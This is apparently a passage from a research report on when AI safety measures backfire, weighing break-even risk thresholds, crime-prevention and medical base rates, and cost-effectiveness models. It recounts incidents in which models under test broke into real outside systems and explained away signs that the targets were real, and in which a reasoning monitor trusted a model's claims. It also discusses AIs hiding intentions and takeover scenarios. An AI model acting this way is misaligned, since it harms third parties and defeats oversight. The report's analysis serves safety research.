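The documents about well-behaved AI made the biggest difference. After assistant training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. People who write about the dangers of AI may therefore be able to offset this backfire by also describing AI that handles those dangers well.

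The experiment doesn't show which kind of harm this is. A rise from 45 to 51 percent could be a fixed addition of 6 points or a proportional increase of 13 percent. To tell them apart, researchers would have to add the same text to models that start at different levels, much as trials on groups of patients with different death rates separated the two effects of the heart drugs.

### Security tests that reached real systems

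Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest case of a safety measure causing actual harm. Anthropic makes the Claude models and tests their hacking skills before release by telling them to break into simulated computer systems. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

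In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering test records for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Nine days before the first report, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

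This is added harm because the tests themselves created the danger. Anthropic had told the models to attack and had switched off the safeguards that protect released versions. The incidents were far from catastrophic, and one run in 23,500 is not an estimate of the chance that a test will cause a catastrophe.

The tests also produced useful knowledge. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic recreated one kind of faulty test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents. If so, testers can avoid most of the harm while keeping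 most of the benefit.

The incidents are also evidence that safety checks can give false reassurance, since Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A newer Anthropic monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already warned in a review of an Anthropic risk report that models may notice when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

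Tests can miss serious problems, but false reassurance counts as a backfire only if it leads somebody to take a risk they would have avoided without the test. If the developer would have released the model anyway, a missed fault does no extra damage. In an interview excerpted in the forum post *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, describes how reassurance could change behavior. He says people think they have solved more of the problem than they have and move on to other things, but this remains a conjecture.

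### The argument that safety work postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that many safety measures do harm even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has four premises:

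1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

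We should therefore not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

The first premise matters most. Suppose a measure prevents failure altogether in a fraction g of the cases where it would have happened, and makes the remaining failures worse by a fraction k. The expected loss falls from pL to p(1 − g)(1 + k)L, so the measure's efficacy is

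1 − (1 − g)(1 + k)

If failure is certain whatever anyone does, g is zero and any postponement that makes the failure worse does harm. If the measure prevents one failure in ten, it helps unless the remaining failures become more than 11 percent worse. If it prevents half of them, the rest can become up to twice as bad before the measure does harm. The harm is proportional to p.

An optimist will reply that failure is not inevitable, because safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if the two were evenly matched, chance would sometimes put destruction ahead. These are reasons to expect a low g, but they are far from showing that g is zero.

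Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. They object that this can make the date of failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows faster and faster over time. Suppose damage rises with the square of the number of years until failure. A failure certain in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. They accept that measures that both prevent falls and soften them, like handles fixed to the rock face, could be a great idea.

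The third premise faces a different objection, which they illustrate with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first attack will be larger because it will hit the town, but you will still have saved 2,000 lives. So the size of the first failure is a poor guide to the total damage unless an early failure changes what happens later. Cappelen and colleagues reply that it might, since an attack on the village could lead the town to protect itself.

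Preventing small accidents could backfire if they serve as warnings, because the public could become complacent without them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want campaigners to use accidents to win a ban on dangerous AI research, though they stress that this doesn't mean causing accidents or allowing them to happen. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can present a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a large one may come too late to help. They add that there may be no warning if an AI hides its intentions until it is powerful. Preventing small accidents also teaches people how to prevent large ones. The 2026 security incidents fit both accounts. Anthropic first played down the alignment failure, but later cited the difficulty of detecting such behaviour as a reason to slow development.

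None of this is an argument against pausing AI development, as a reader pointed out under a forum post of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract. A pause stops AI from becoming more capable, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

### The measure raises another risk

Many proposals for safer AI would leave fewer groups in control of it. In another interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that this is attractive because a few companies can coordinate more easily and are easier for governments to regulate. But Toner adds that small groups with great power have usually been bad for everyone else.

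The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, points out that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent, and that their views on concentrating power differ accordingly. Safety measures that add some harm of their own produce this kind of disagreement. A licensing scheme that cuts the risk of losing control by a tenth but adds half a percentage point of risk of an equally bad tyranny looks worthwhile to someone who puts the first risk at 50 percent and harmful to someone who puts it at 0.1 percent.

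Concentration might not even reduce the risk of losing control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a simple model in which a world with many powerful AIs is safer than a world with one. The outcome with a single AI depends entirely on whether it is aligned, whereas if there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones secure a share of the world's resources for humanity. This advantage disappears if the AIs fight or if the misaligned ones are stronger.

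Technical work can also give power to people who would misuse it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably follows instructions, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They recommend combining alignment with better governance and methods for controlling AI. The harm is proportional when alignment makes misuse possible by preventing an AI takeover, and added when the technique makes AI more useful to a dictator in a world that faced no takeover.

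Great-power conflict is another added harm, because a war over AI could happen even if the AI itself were safe. Fudenberg and Koh cite some plans for cooperation between the United States and China that rely on each side threatening to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. Such threats may keep the peace, but carrying one out could start a war.

Sterri and Skjelbred are unusually open about how their proposal might go wrong. They want to use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to win a ban on advanced AI research, a strategy that may mean letting automation proceed quickly. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could also lead skilled people to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power and make nuclear war more likely.

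Campaigns for AI safety can also turn people against it. Karnofsky says this happens more easily in AI than in global health, because some coalition always wants the opposite. If one political party comes to see safety rules as its opponents' cause, it may repeal them when it takes office. That harm is proportional, since losing the rules matters only if AI is dangerous. Political conflict that led to violence would be an added harm.

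### The prevented outcome was not the worse one

A measure can also prevent an AI takeover but leave the world worse off. Karnofsky raises the possibility that AI systems would have better values than people, in which case alignment would keep humanity in charge and let it impose its "dumb ideas" on the universe forever. A less exotic possibility is that a human dictator uses obedient AI to take over instead.

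Suppose that whenever the measure prevents an AI takeover, a human takeover follows with probability s, and that its loss is T. Each success then saves L but costs sT on average. The measure's efficacy falls from g to

g × (1 − sT/L)

If s is 50 percent and a human takeover is one and a half times as bad as an AI takeover, an efficacy of 10 percent falls to 2.5 percent. In the usual example, the break-even probability p* then rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. If s is still 50 percent but a human takeover is more than twice as bad, the measure does more harm than good at every p, so this too is proportional harm.

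All of this is conjecture, and part of it is a value judgement. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AI takeover would probably be a catastrophe, because humanity would lose control of its future and might die out. Someone who thinks a human takeover would be worse needs to explain why, and also why preventing an AI takeover would often lead to a human one.

### What would show a backfire happening

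A route is easier to take seriously, or to dismiss, if the analyst can name something that would show it happening.

| Route | Kind of harm | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work speeds up AI development | Proportional | A safety technique raises general test scores, or investors fund products that depend on it |
| Solving visible problems brings deployment forward | Proportional | A company holds back a model because of one problem and releases it soon after solving that problem |
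| Developers feel protected | Proportional | Firms speed up after a new protection comes in |
| A measure slows only one developer | Proportional | That developer cuts its safety testing to catch up |
| Harsh control provokes AI systems | Added if they would otherwise have been peaceful | Models resist more when they expect their developers to delete them |
| Text about misaligned AI changes behaviour | Unclear | Large models trained on the text behave worse in realistic tasks |
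| Safety tests do damage | Added | Logs show models reaching systems outside the test |
| False reassurance | Proportional | Developers drop other safeguards after a model passes |
| Postponed failure | Proportional | Accidents become rarer but more severe |
| Lost warnings | Proportional | Governments act only after accidents and lose interest in quiet periods |
| Concentration of power | Added | Officials use licensing powers against rivals or critics |
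| Misuse of aligned AI | Either | A technique makes models more obedient to people with harmful aims |
| Great-power conflict | Added | Governments threaten or attack each other's data centres |
| Political polarization | Usually proportional | Support for safety rules splits along party lines after a campaign |
| Human takeover replaces AI takeover | Proportional | Nothing decisive in advance |

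Several rows can describe the same event. If a model passes an inspection and its developer then cancels further checks and releases it a year early, that could count as false reassurance, earlier deployment and a developer who feels protected. The analyst should count the harm only once, then put proportional harms into h and added harms into d in the combined formula from the previous section. The list will still be incomplete, and the missing entries may include benefits as well as harms.

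## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

A catastrophe happens at most once, so nobody can count how often an AI safety measure has prevented or caused one. An analyst has to get q, g and h from expert judgement, the record of measures in other fields, or separate estimates for each way the measure could backfire.

### What one expert's odds imply

Rob Wiblin interviewed Holden Karnofsky, who had recently joined Anthropic, in July 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether people working on well-defined AI safety projects could be 60 percent confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought 60 to 40 was more reasonable for smaller aims. For people who hope to improve the long-run future, he put the odds at "worse than 51/49" and expected them to move closer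 to even as people thought of more considerations. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in.

If the benefit and harm are equally large, p* for the usual example measure is 5 percent when the odds of benefit to harm are 51 to 49, as in the earlier table. At odds of 50.05 to 49.95, p* rises to 100 percent.

But it isn't clear what the 49 percent covers. Wiblin's question grouped neutral outcomes with harmful ones. Wiblin also said that most of this work will probably make no difference, so the odds might apply only to the work that has some effect. The table gives three readings, with invented figures for the chance of no effect.

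| Reading of "51 to 49" | Net efficacy (m) | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 51% helpful, 29% no effect, 20% harmful | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| 51% helpful, 49% harmful | 0.2% | 5% |
| 90% no effect, the other 10% split 51 to 49 | 0.02% | 50% |

The highest threshold is more than 150 times the lowest, so anyone asking an expert for odds should ask separately about the chance of no effect.

The odds also don't show how large the harm would be relative to the benefit. With q at 49 percent, p* falls to 0.38 percent if a backfire is half as large as the benefit, but the measure is harmful on average if a backfire is 5 percent larger than the benefit. Karnofsky worries about AI systems taking over and about the wrong people taking over, and thinks that reducing one danger can increase the other, but he doesn't say by how much.

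Nobody can check these odds against a track record. They also cover the next several billion years and moral questions such as whether an AI takeover would be bad at all, so their scope is broader than that of a break-even calculation for a catastrophe in the coming decades. Wiblin thought odds of 60 to 40 were about right for some technical work judged over 20 to 50 years. If every project either helped or did an equal amount of harm, those odds would put p* at 0.5 percent.

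### How often measures in other fields do harm

Another way to estimate q is to choose a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and count how many did harm. Crime prevention is a useful reference class because researchers have compared hundreds of programmes with control groups. Joan McCord's *Cures That Harm* (2003) describes five types of programme that looked promising and were well run but did harm. Finding out how common such cases are requires systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question according to fixed rules.

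Fifteen reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a network that gathers evidence on social programmes, cover 574 evaluations of crime prevention programmes aimed at individuals. Cochrane is the Campbell Collaboration's counterpart in medicine. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues examined 1,567 treatments that researchers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examines what Cochrane reviewers advised.

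| Sample | What counted as harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 645 results from 574 crime prevention evaluations | Significantly worse offending than in the control group | 3.4% |
| 1,567 medical treatments | Any statistically significant harmful effect | 8.1% |
| The 577 of those treatments whose harms the reviews had quantified | The same | 22% |
| 852 Cochrane reviews | Reviewers advised against at least one treatment or could not recommend it | 16.3% |

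The crime figure comes closest to this report's definition of a backfire, because it concerns the outcome the programmes were meant to improve. Of the 645 results, 22 (about 3 percent) showed significant harm, 36 percent showed a benefit and about 61 percent showed no significant effect, so roughly 9 percent of the significant effects were harmful. Even if no programme had any effect, about 16 results would look harmful by chance. Small studies can also miss real harm. The choice of reference class matters too, since 5 of 32 boot camp evaluations found harm but only 1 of 53 anti-bullying evaluations did.

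The medical figures count side effects, so they can include treatments that do more good than harm, such as a drug that causes nausea but saves lives. They also depend on what researchers measured. The 8.1 percent rate counts treatments with unmeasured harms as harmless, and it would rise to 71 percent if all of those treatments were harmful. The 22 percent rate may be too high for medicine as a whole, because researchers have more reason to measure harm where they suspect it.

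Trials of new treatments against established ones give odds closer to Karnofsky's. According to BioSpace's *New Treatments in Clinical Trials Batting 500, The Cochrane Library Reveals*, new treatments do better only slightly more often than established ones. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* found that new treatments did better in 61 percent of comparisons in trials funded by a British public programme, with a margin of error from 50 to 72 percent. These odds show how poorly researchers predict improvements, but they are not a rate of backfire, because a new treatment that loses to an established one may still be better than nothing.

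There is a good case for using such rates for AI measures. Like AI measures, crime prevention programmes have well-meaning designers and plausible theories, and they go wrong because of how people react. For example, bringing delinquent boys together for help can let them encourage each other's bad behaviour. A base rate makes it harder for analysts to treat their own measure as an exception. Howick and colleagues recall that experts once recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs so that they wouldn't choke on vomit. Large studies later found that this raised the risk of sudden infant death.

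The objection is that researchers in those fields can repeat their experiments and learn from them. They can stop a trial if the treated group does worse, and leave whatever did the damage out of the next programme. An AI law applies to a whole country or the whole world at once, with no control group and perhaps no second attempt.

Even repeated studies can leave it unclear whether an intervention causes harm. Second responder programmes arrange follow-up visits to families after the police have dealt with abuse. *Effects of second responder programs on repeat incidents of family abuse* describes experiments in New York after which victims reported more new incidents. Greater trust in the police could explain the extra reports to the authorities, but victims also told research interviewers about more abuse. Studies elsewhere found less abuse after such visits.

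Feedback can also take decades. McCord followed up a counselling programme for boys after thirty years and found that it had done harm. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) found no important difference in deaths between the treated boys and the control group after 72 years, which suggests that the earlier harm had not lasted.

In crime prevention, 9 percent of the measures that have an effect are harmful. For AI measures, that figure is more likely to be too low than too high. AI companies compete and react to each other's moves, and nobody has had the chance to weed out the measures that backfire. How much higher the figure should be is a matter of judgement, and it strongly affects p*. Suppose that 61 percent of AI measures do nothing and that benefits and harms are both 10 percent of the risk. Then p* is about 0.3 percent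 if 9 percent of the measures that have an effect are harmful, and about 13 percent if 49 percent are.

### People look harder for benefits than for harms

People who favour a project tend to study its benefits more closely than its harms, which makes estimates of g too high and estimates of q and h too low. Howick and colleagues found that reviews had quantified harms for only 37 percent of treatments, and rarely for treatments other than drugs. An analyst who read only journals would have missed 15 of the 22 crime prevention evaluations that found harm.

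Doctors show a similar pattern. *Clinicians’ Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies of 13,011 clinicians. Most participants underestimated the harm for 34 percent of the outcomes and overestimated it for 5 percent. Where studies measured expected benefit, most participants overestimated it for 32 percent of the outcomes and underestimated it for 9 percent. *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* adds that the clinicians who most overestimated the benefits of treatments were also likely to prescribe them.

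The bias isn't universal. *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* found that British family doctors overestimated both benefits and harms, perhaps because their patients come back with side effects. People who design AI measures rarely get such feedback. Opponents of a measure have the reverse bias. For example, a company that would have to pay for inspections has a strong incentive to look for ways they could backfire.

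Slightly overestimating the benefit and slightly underestimating the harm can together make p* much too low. In the earlier example with g and h at 10 percent and q at 30 percent, p* was 0.25 percent. If g is really 8 percent and h 12 percent, p* doubles. One precaution is to have a supporter and an opponent of the measure each estimate both the benefits and the harms, then explain where they differ.

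### When the most optimistic person acts

Even unbiased estimates can lead to too many harmful measures if any one of several people can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in their model wants what is best for all, but each person estimates an action's value with some random error. A harmful action goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value enough.

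Suppose several laboratories have each discovered the same safety technique, and publishing it would in fact raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 percent because it also speeds up AI development. Its net efficacy is therefore minus 1 percent. Each laboratory makes an independent estimate, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and publishes if the estimate is positive. A single laboratory has a 16 percent chance of making that mistake. With N laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is

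1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

| Laboratories able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

A laboratory that publishes believes, on average, that the technique will remove about 0.5 percent of the risk. Its calculation looks sound to the laboratory itself, but the other laboratories' decision not to publish is a warning sign.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for everyone to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous. A person acting alone can instead ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else's estimate is lower. If, as in their example, the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors do, a laboratory would publish only if its estimate was above 0.54 percent when there are two laboratories,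 or above 1 percent when there are four. With four, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful technique falls from 50 to about 9 percent, while a technique that would lower the risk by 1 percent still has a 94 percent chance of publication.

The third remedy is to let a group decide, by law, custom or majority vote. Where a vote is impractical, each person can choose to act only if a majority would probably agree. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

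The curse applies mainly to grants, publications and campaigns that one organisation can undertake alone. It applies less to laws, which need many people's consent. A treaty that every country must ratify has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic country can block it even if it would do good.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among those who did great good by defying others. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One commenter adds that new technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse. That is a serious concern with AI, but people who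 work on AI safety often read the same arguments, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. This weakens the curse, but also makes their agreement less reassuring.

### Estimating each route separately

A single guess at q doesn't show the reasons behind it, so it is better to estimate each route to harm separately, with one figure for its probability and another for its size. People who agree that false reassurance is likely may disagree about how much damage it would do, and a combined figure would hide that disagreement.

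It is often easier to put an upper limit on the size of the harm than on its probability. For example, false reassurance under the inspection law can do no more damage than the loss of the safeguards that developers abandon. If developers' own tests prevent one in eleven of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, dropping all the tests would raise the risk by 10 percent, and dropping half would raise it by 5 percent.

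The next table gives invented estimates for the law, with a plausible range in brackets after each.

| What might happen | Probability | Change in risk if it does | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors catch dangerous models | 50% (30 to 70%) | −10% (−5 to −15%) | −5% |
| Developers drop some of their own tests | 30% (10 to 50%) | +5% (2 to 10%) | +1.5% |
| Development moves to a country without inspectors | 10% (5 to 20%) | +10% (5 to 15%) | +1% |

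The last column adds up to a 2.5 percent reduction in risk, so net efficacy is 2.5 percent and p* is 0.4 percent at the usual cost. Adding the percentages is accurate enough for changes this small. Net efficacy would be minus 6.5 percent if every estimate were at the bad end of its range, and about 10 percent if every estimate were at the good end. The next section shows how to work out the likelihood of values in between.

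If the three events are independent, the probability of backfire, q, is 20 percent. This is lower than the 40 percent one gets by adding the probabilities of the two harmful routes, because a route can do some harm without cancelling the whole benefit. If inspectors catch dangerous models, the law backfires only when both harmful routes occur, and the probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5 percent. If inspectors catch nothing, either route is enough, which adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 18.5 percent. The same method gives a 35 percent chance of no net effect and a 45 percent chance of a net benefit. The average benefit, g, is 8.5 percent of the risk, and the average harm, h, is about 6.6 percent.

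The final check is to compare q with its flip point, the highest tolerable chance of backfire from the earlier section. With p at 5 percent, the law has to remove at least 0.2 percent of the risk to repay its cost. Keeping g, h and the chance of no effect fixed, the flip point solves

(0.65 − q) × 8.5% − q × 6.6% = 0.2%

which gives a q of about 35 percent. The estimate of 20 percent is well below that. If the flip point lies outside the whole plausible range for q, further argument about q can't change the decision. If it lies inside the range, more evidence about q could be worth paying for.

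The same check works for a single route and shows what to investigate first. If reassured developers would drop half their tests, the law would stop being worthwhile only if the probability of that happening exceeded 76 percent, which is above the plausible range's upper limit of 50 percent. If they would drop all their tests, the threshold is 38 percent, which is inside the range. The analyst should therefore first find out how many of their own tests developers would drop, for instance by studying what companies in other industries did when outside inspections began.

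## Computing over the whole distribution

The break-even formula uses only the mean of the efficacy distribution, which is often all an analyst needs. The inspection law has a 35 percent chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 15 percent chance of adding a tenth, so its net efficacy is 2 percent. A measure that is certain to remove 2 percent of the risk has the same net efficacy and, at the same cost, the same p*. The wider spread of the law's results doesn't change the expected loss, though a later section covers whether it should still count against the law.

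This shortcut is valid only if efficacy is unrelated to the level of risk. An estimate such as "p is 5 percent" is an average over scenarios that differ in how hard AI is to control and how careful its developers are. A measure that works best in the dangerous scenarios removes more risk than its mean efficacy suggests, and one that backfires there removes less.

### When efficacy varies with the risk

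Let P be the probability of catastrophe in a particular scenario and E the measure's efficacy in that scenario. Their means over all scenarios are p and m, so write P as p + u and E as m + v, where u and v are the deviations from the means. The measure lowers the risk in each scenario by P × E, which is

pm + pv + mu + uv

The deviations u and v average zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we average over scenarios. The average of uv is the covariance of risk and efficacy, which is positive if they tend to be high together. Therefore

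expected risk reduction = p × m + cov(P, E)

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one dangerous and one fairly safe, and the measure helps in the first but backfires in the second.

| | Dangerous world | Safer world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the measure | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
| Efficacy | 10% | −10% | 0% |
| Reduction in risk | 5 points | −0.1 points | 2.45 points |

The mean efficacy is zero, but the measure cuts the expected risk by 2.45 percentage points, entirely because of the covariance. If the measure instead backfires in the dangerous world and helps in the safer one, it raises the expected risk by 2.45 points.

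Dividing the expected reduction by p gives the risk-weighted efficacy, in which each scenario counts in proportion to its risk. Here it is 2.45 / 25.5, or 9.6 percent. Using it in place of m gives a p* of about 0.1 percent at the usual cost.

That threshold is right for someone who thinks both worlds are less dangerous by the same factor. But people may disagree about p because they disagree about which world they live in. If the two risks stay at 50 and 1 percent and only the probability w of the dangerous world changes, the expected reduction is 5w − 0.1(1 − w) percentage points. This equals the cost, 0.01 points, when w is about 2.2 percent, which makes the overall probability of catastrophe about 2.1 percent. This threshold is twenty times the earlier one because lowering w also lowers the risk-weighted efficacy.

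The effect of the covariance is easier to judge in terms of the correlation r between risk and efficacy:

risk-weighted efficacy = m + r × (standard deviation of E) × (standard deviation of P) / p

For the inspection law, m is 2 percent and the standard deviation of efficacy is about 6.8 percent. Suppose the standard deviation of the risk equals its mean, which is nearly true in the two-world example. A correlation of −0.3 between efficacy and risk cancels the law's whole benefit, while a correlation of 0.3 doubles the benefit and halves p* to 0.25 percent. Both correlations are plausible. The correlation could be negative because inspectors' tests might mislead people most when models are deceptive, which is also when the risk is high. It could be positive because governments might enforce the law best when the danger is obvious.

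Efficacy need not rise or fall steadily with risk. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, points out that spending can't make AI safe if the technical problems are too hard, and isn't needed if they are easy. Suppose easy, middling and hard worlds are equally likely, with risks of 1, 20 and 90 percent, and a project removes a tenth of the risk in the middling world and none in the others. Its mean efficacy is 3.3 percent, but its risk-weighted efficacy is 1.8 percent. An analyst who used the plain mean would estimate nearly twice the true benefit.

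A fixed added harm makes efficacy vary with the existing risk, because it is a larger fraction of a small risk than of a large one. If a measure removes a tenth of the existing risk and always adds 0.05 percentage points, its efficacy is 9 percent where the risk is 5 percent and minus 40 percent where the risk is 0.1 percent. If these two scenarios are equally likely, the mean efficacy is minus 15.5 percent, yet the measure cuts the expected risk by about 0.2 percentage points. The safe procedure in all these cases is to multiply risk by efficacy within each scenario before averaging.

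### Monte Carlo simulation

When several inputs are uncertain, there are too many scenarios to list by hand. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the expected value, and their spread shows how much the result varies because the inputs are uncertain.

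In the previous section's table for the inspection law, net efficacy was 2.5 percent at the best estimates and ranged from −6.5 to about 10 percent. To find out how likely the values in between are, we can give each input a triangular distribution, which peaks at the best estimate and falls linearly to zero at the ends of that input's range. If the inputs are independent, the mean net efficacy is about 2.1 percent, and 90 percent of draws fall between about −0.3 and 4.7 percent. The mean is below 2.5 percent because some of the input ranges extend further towards more harm than towards less.

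About 8 percent of the draws are negative. This is the chance that an analyst who learned the true probabilities and sizes would find the law harmful on average, which is different from the 20 percent chance that the law backfires. The 8 percent figure matters for deciding whether to investigate further, but someone who has to decide now needs only the mean, which gives a p* of about 0.47 percent.

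If the law's three effects are positively correlated, extreme values of net efficacy become more likely. With perfect correlation, net efficacy would be negative in nearly 20 percent of the draws, but its mean would stay the same because it is the sum of the effects. A correlation between risk and efficacy would change the mean of their product, which the simulation uses.

Calculating p* for every draw and averaging the answers is also a mistake. For the usual example measure with a 30 percent chance of backfire, the formula gives 0.1 percent for a success and minus 0.1 percent for a backfire, for a weighted average of 0.04 percent. That is lower than the threshold for certain success. Averaging the reductions in risk first and then dividing gives the correct figure, 0.25 percent. The next section covers a related error, averaging the best level of spending for each draw.

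### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released an early model that gives backfire an explicit probability. The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, using 150,000 draws of each input. Each simulation randomly selects whether a project works, does nothing or backfires, so the results also show how often the money is wasted or does harm. Cutting every result by 30 percent to represent a 30 percent chance of failure would not show those frequencies.

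By default, a large AI misalignment project costing at least $8 billion had a 97.3 percent chance of no effect. If it had an effect, there was a 70 percent chance that it lowered the risk and a 30 percent chance that it raised it, so the overall chances were 1.9 percent for a benefit and 0.8 percent for a backfire. In the comments on the Rethink Priorities announcement, NunoSempere misread the 2.7 percent chance of any effect, rounded to 3 percent, as the chance of success. Another user, Mo Putera, corrected this.

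According to one user's notes on the default settings, a backfire adds 30 percent as much risk as a success removes. The table applies the project's odds to the usual example measure, with backfires of different sizes.

| Size of a backfire | Net efficacy (m) | p* |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.19% | 5.3% |
| 30% as large as a success | 0.16% | 6.1% |
| As large as a success | 0.11% | 9.3% |
| More than 2.33 times as large | Negative | None |

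With the smaller backfire, the possible harm hardly changes the threshold. The 97.3 percent chance of no effect matters much more because it multiplies p* by 37.

These defaults are weak evidence about real projects. Rethink Priorities had hoped to supply authoritative figures, but its staff could not agree on them and told users to trust the defaults very little. NunoSempere thought $8 billion ought to buy a better chance of success. Shiller accepted that the chance of having an impact should perhaps be higher, but thought the chance that the impact was good should then be lower, since a few billion dollars would probably have some effect, good or bad. These two changes can cancel out. If benefits and harms are equally large, a 10 percent chance of an effect with odds of 55 to 45 gives a net efficacy of 1 percent, almost the same as under the original settings.

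*Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), from the same team, describes a scenario by Laura Duffy with similar odds, in which a project has a 20 percent chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 55 percent chance of lowering it. For the usual example measure, p* would be 5 percent if a backfire did as much harm as a success did good, but about 1.5 percent if it did half as much.

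Clatterbuck concludes that projects with a very large effect per dollar can withstand a decent chance of backfire, while for more modest projects that chance becomes extremely important. This is true when we ask whether a project beats another use of the money, such as malaria nets. It doesn't apply when we ask whether the project makes the world safer, because if the benefit and the harm both grow tenfold, a project that is harmful on balance becomes ten times more harmful.

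Rethink Priorities launched a successor in May 2026, along with a fund that uses it to divide donations among causes. The new model evaluates real funds instead of template projects, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* gives no general default for the chance of backfire, so the 2023 figures have no direct replacement. The simulated effects can still be negative. As a fund receives more money, the model lowers its effectiveness without distinguishing a falling chance of success from a rising chance of backfire, even though only the latter can turn a good fund into a harmful one. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this limitation.

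### Why the estimated sign kept changing

The 2023 model covered the next 1,000 years by default, but users could extend this to a future in which humanity settles other star systems. With a long future, Rethink Priorities found that the estimated value of existential risk projects swung between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next. The estimate stabilized only after billions of simulations.

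One reason is that a project changes the outcome in very few simulations. A commenter guessed that a project might avert extinction in about 1 simulation in 100,000. Suppose a project changes the outcome that often, 70 percent of the changes are for the better, and every extinction prevented or caused counts equally. A run of 150,000 simulations then contains one or two changes on average. About half of such runs would give a positive estimate, 34 percent would give exactly zero, and 16 percent would give a negative estimate even though the project is beneficial.

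The value of survival also varies enormously between simulations. Shiller explains that a 1 percent difference in the rate at which humanity expands can make a huge difference to the population after 50,000 years. A single simulation can therefore outweigh all the others combined, in which case the average has the same sign as that simulation's result. For example, nine results of +1 and one of −100 have an average of −9.1. This leads to Shiller's rule of thumb that if a project backfires in a quarter of the cases that matter, about a quarter of the runs will have a negative average.

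To see why the model needed billions of simulations, ask how many it takes for the average to be two standard errors away from zero. The number is roughly

4 × variance of the results / (mean of the results)²

In the example with equal stakes, this is 2.5 million. If almost all the value lies in one possible future out of a thousand, the number is a thousand times larger, or 2.5 billion.

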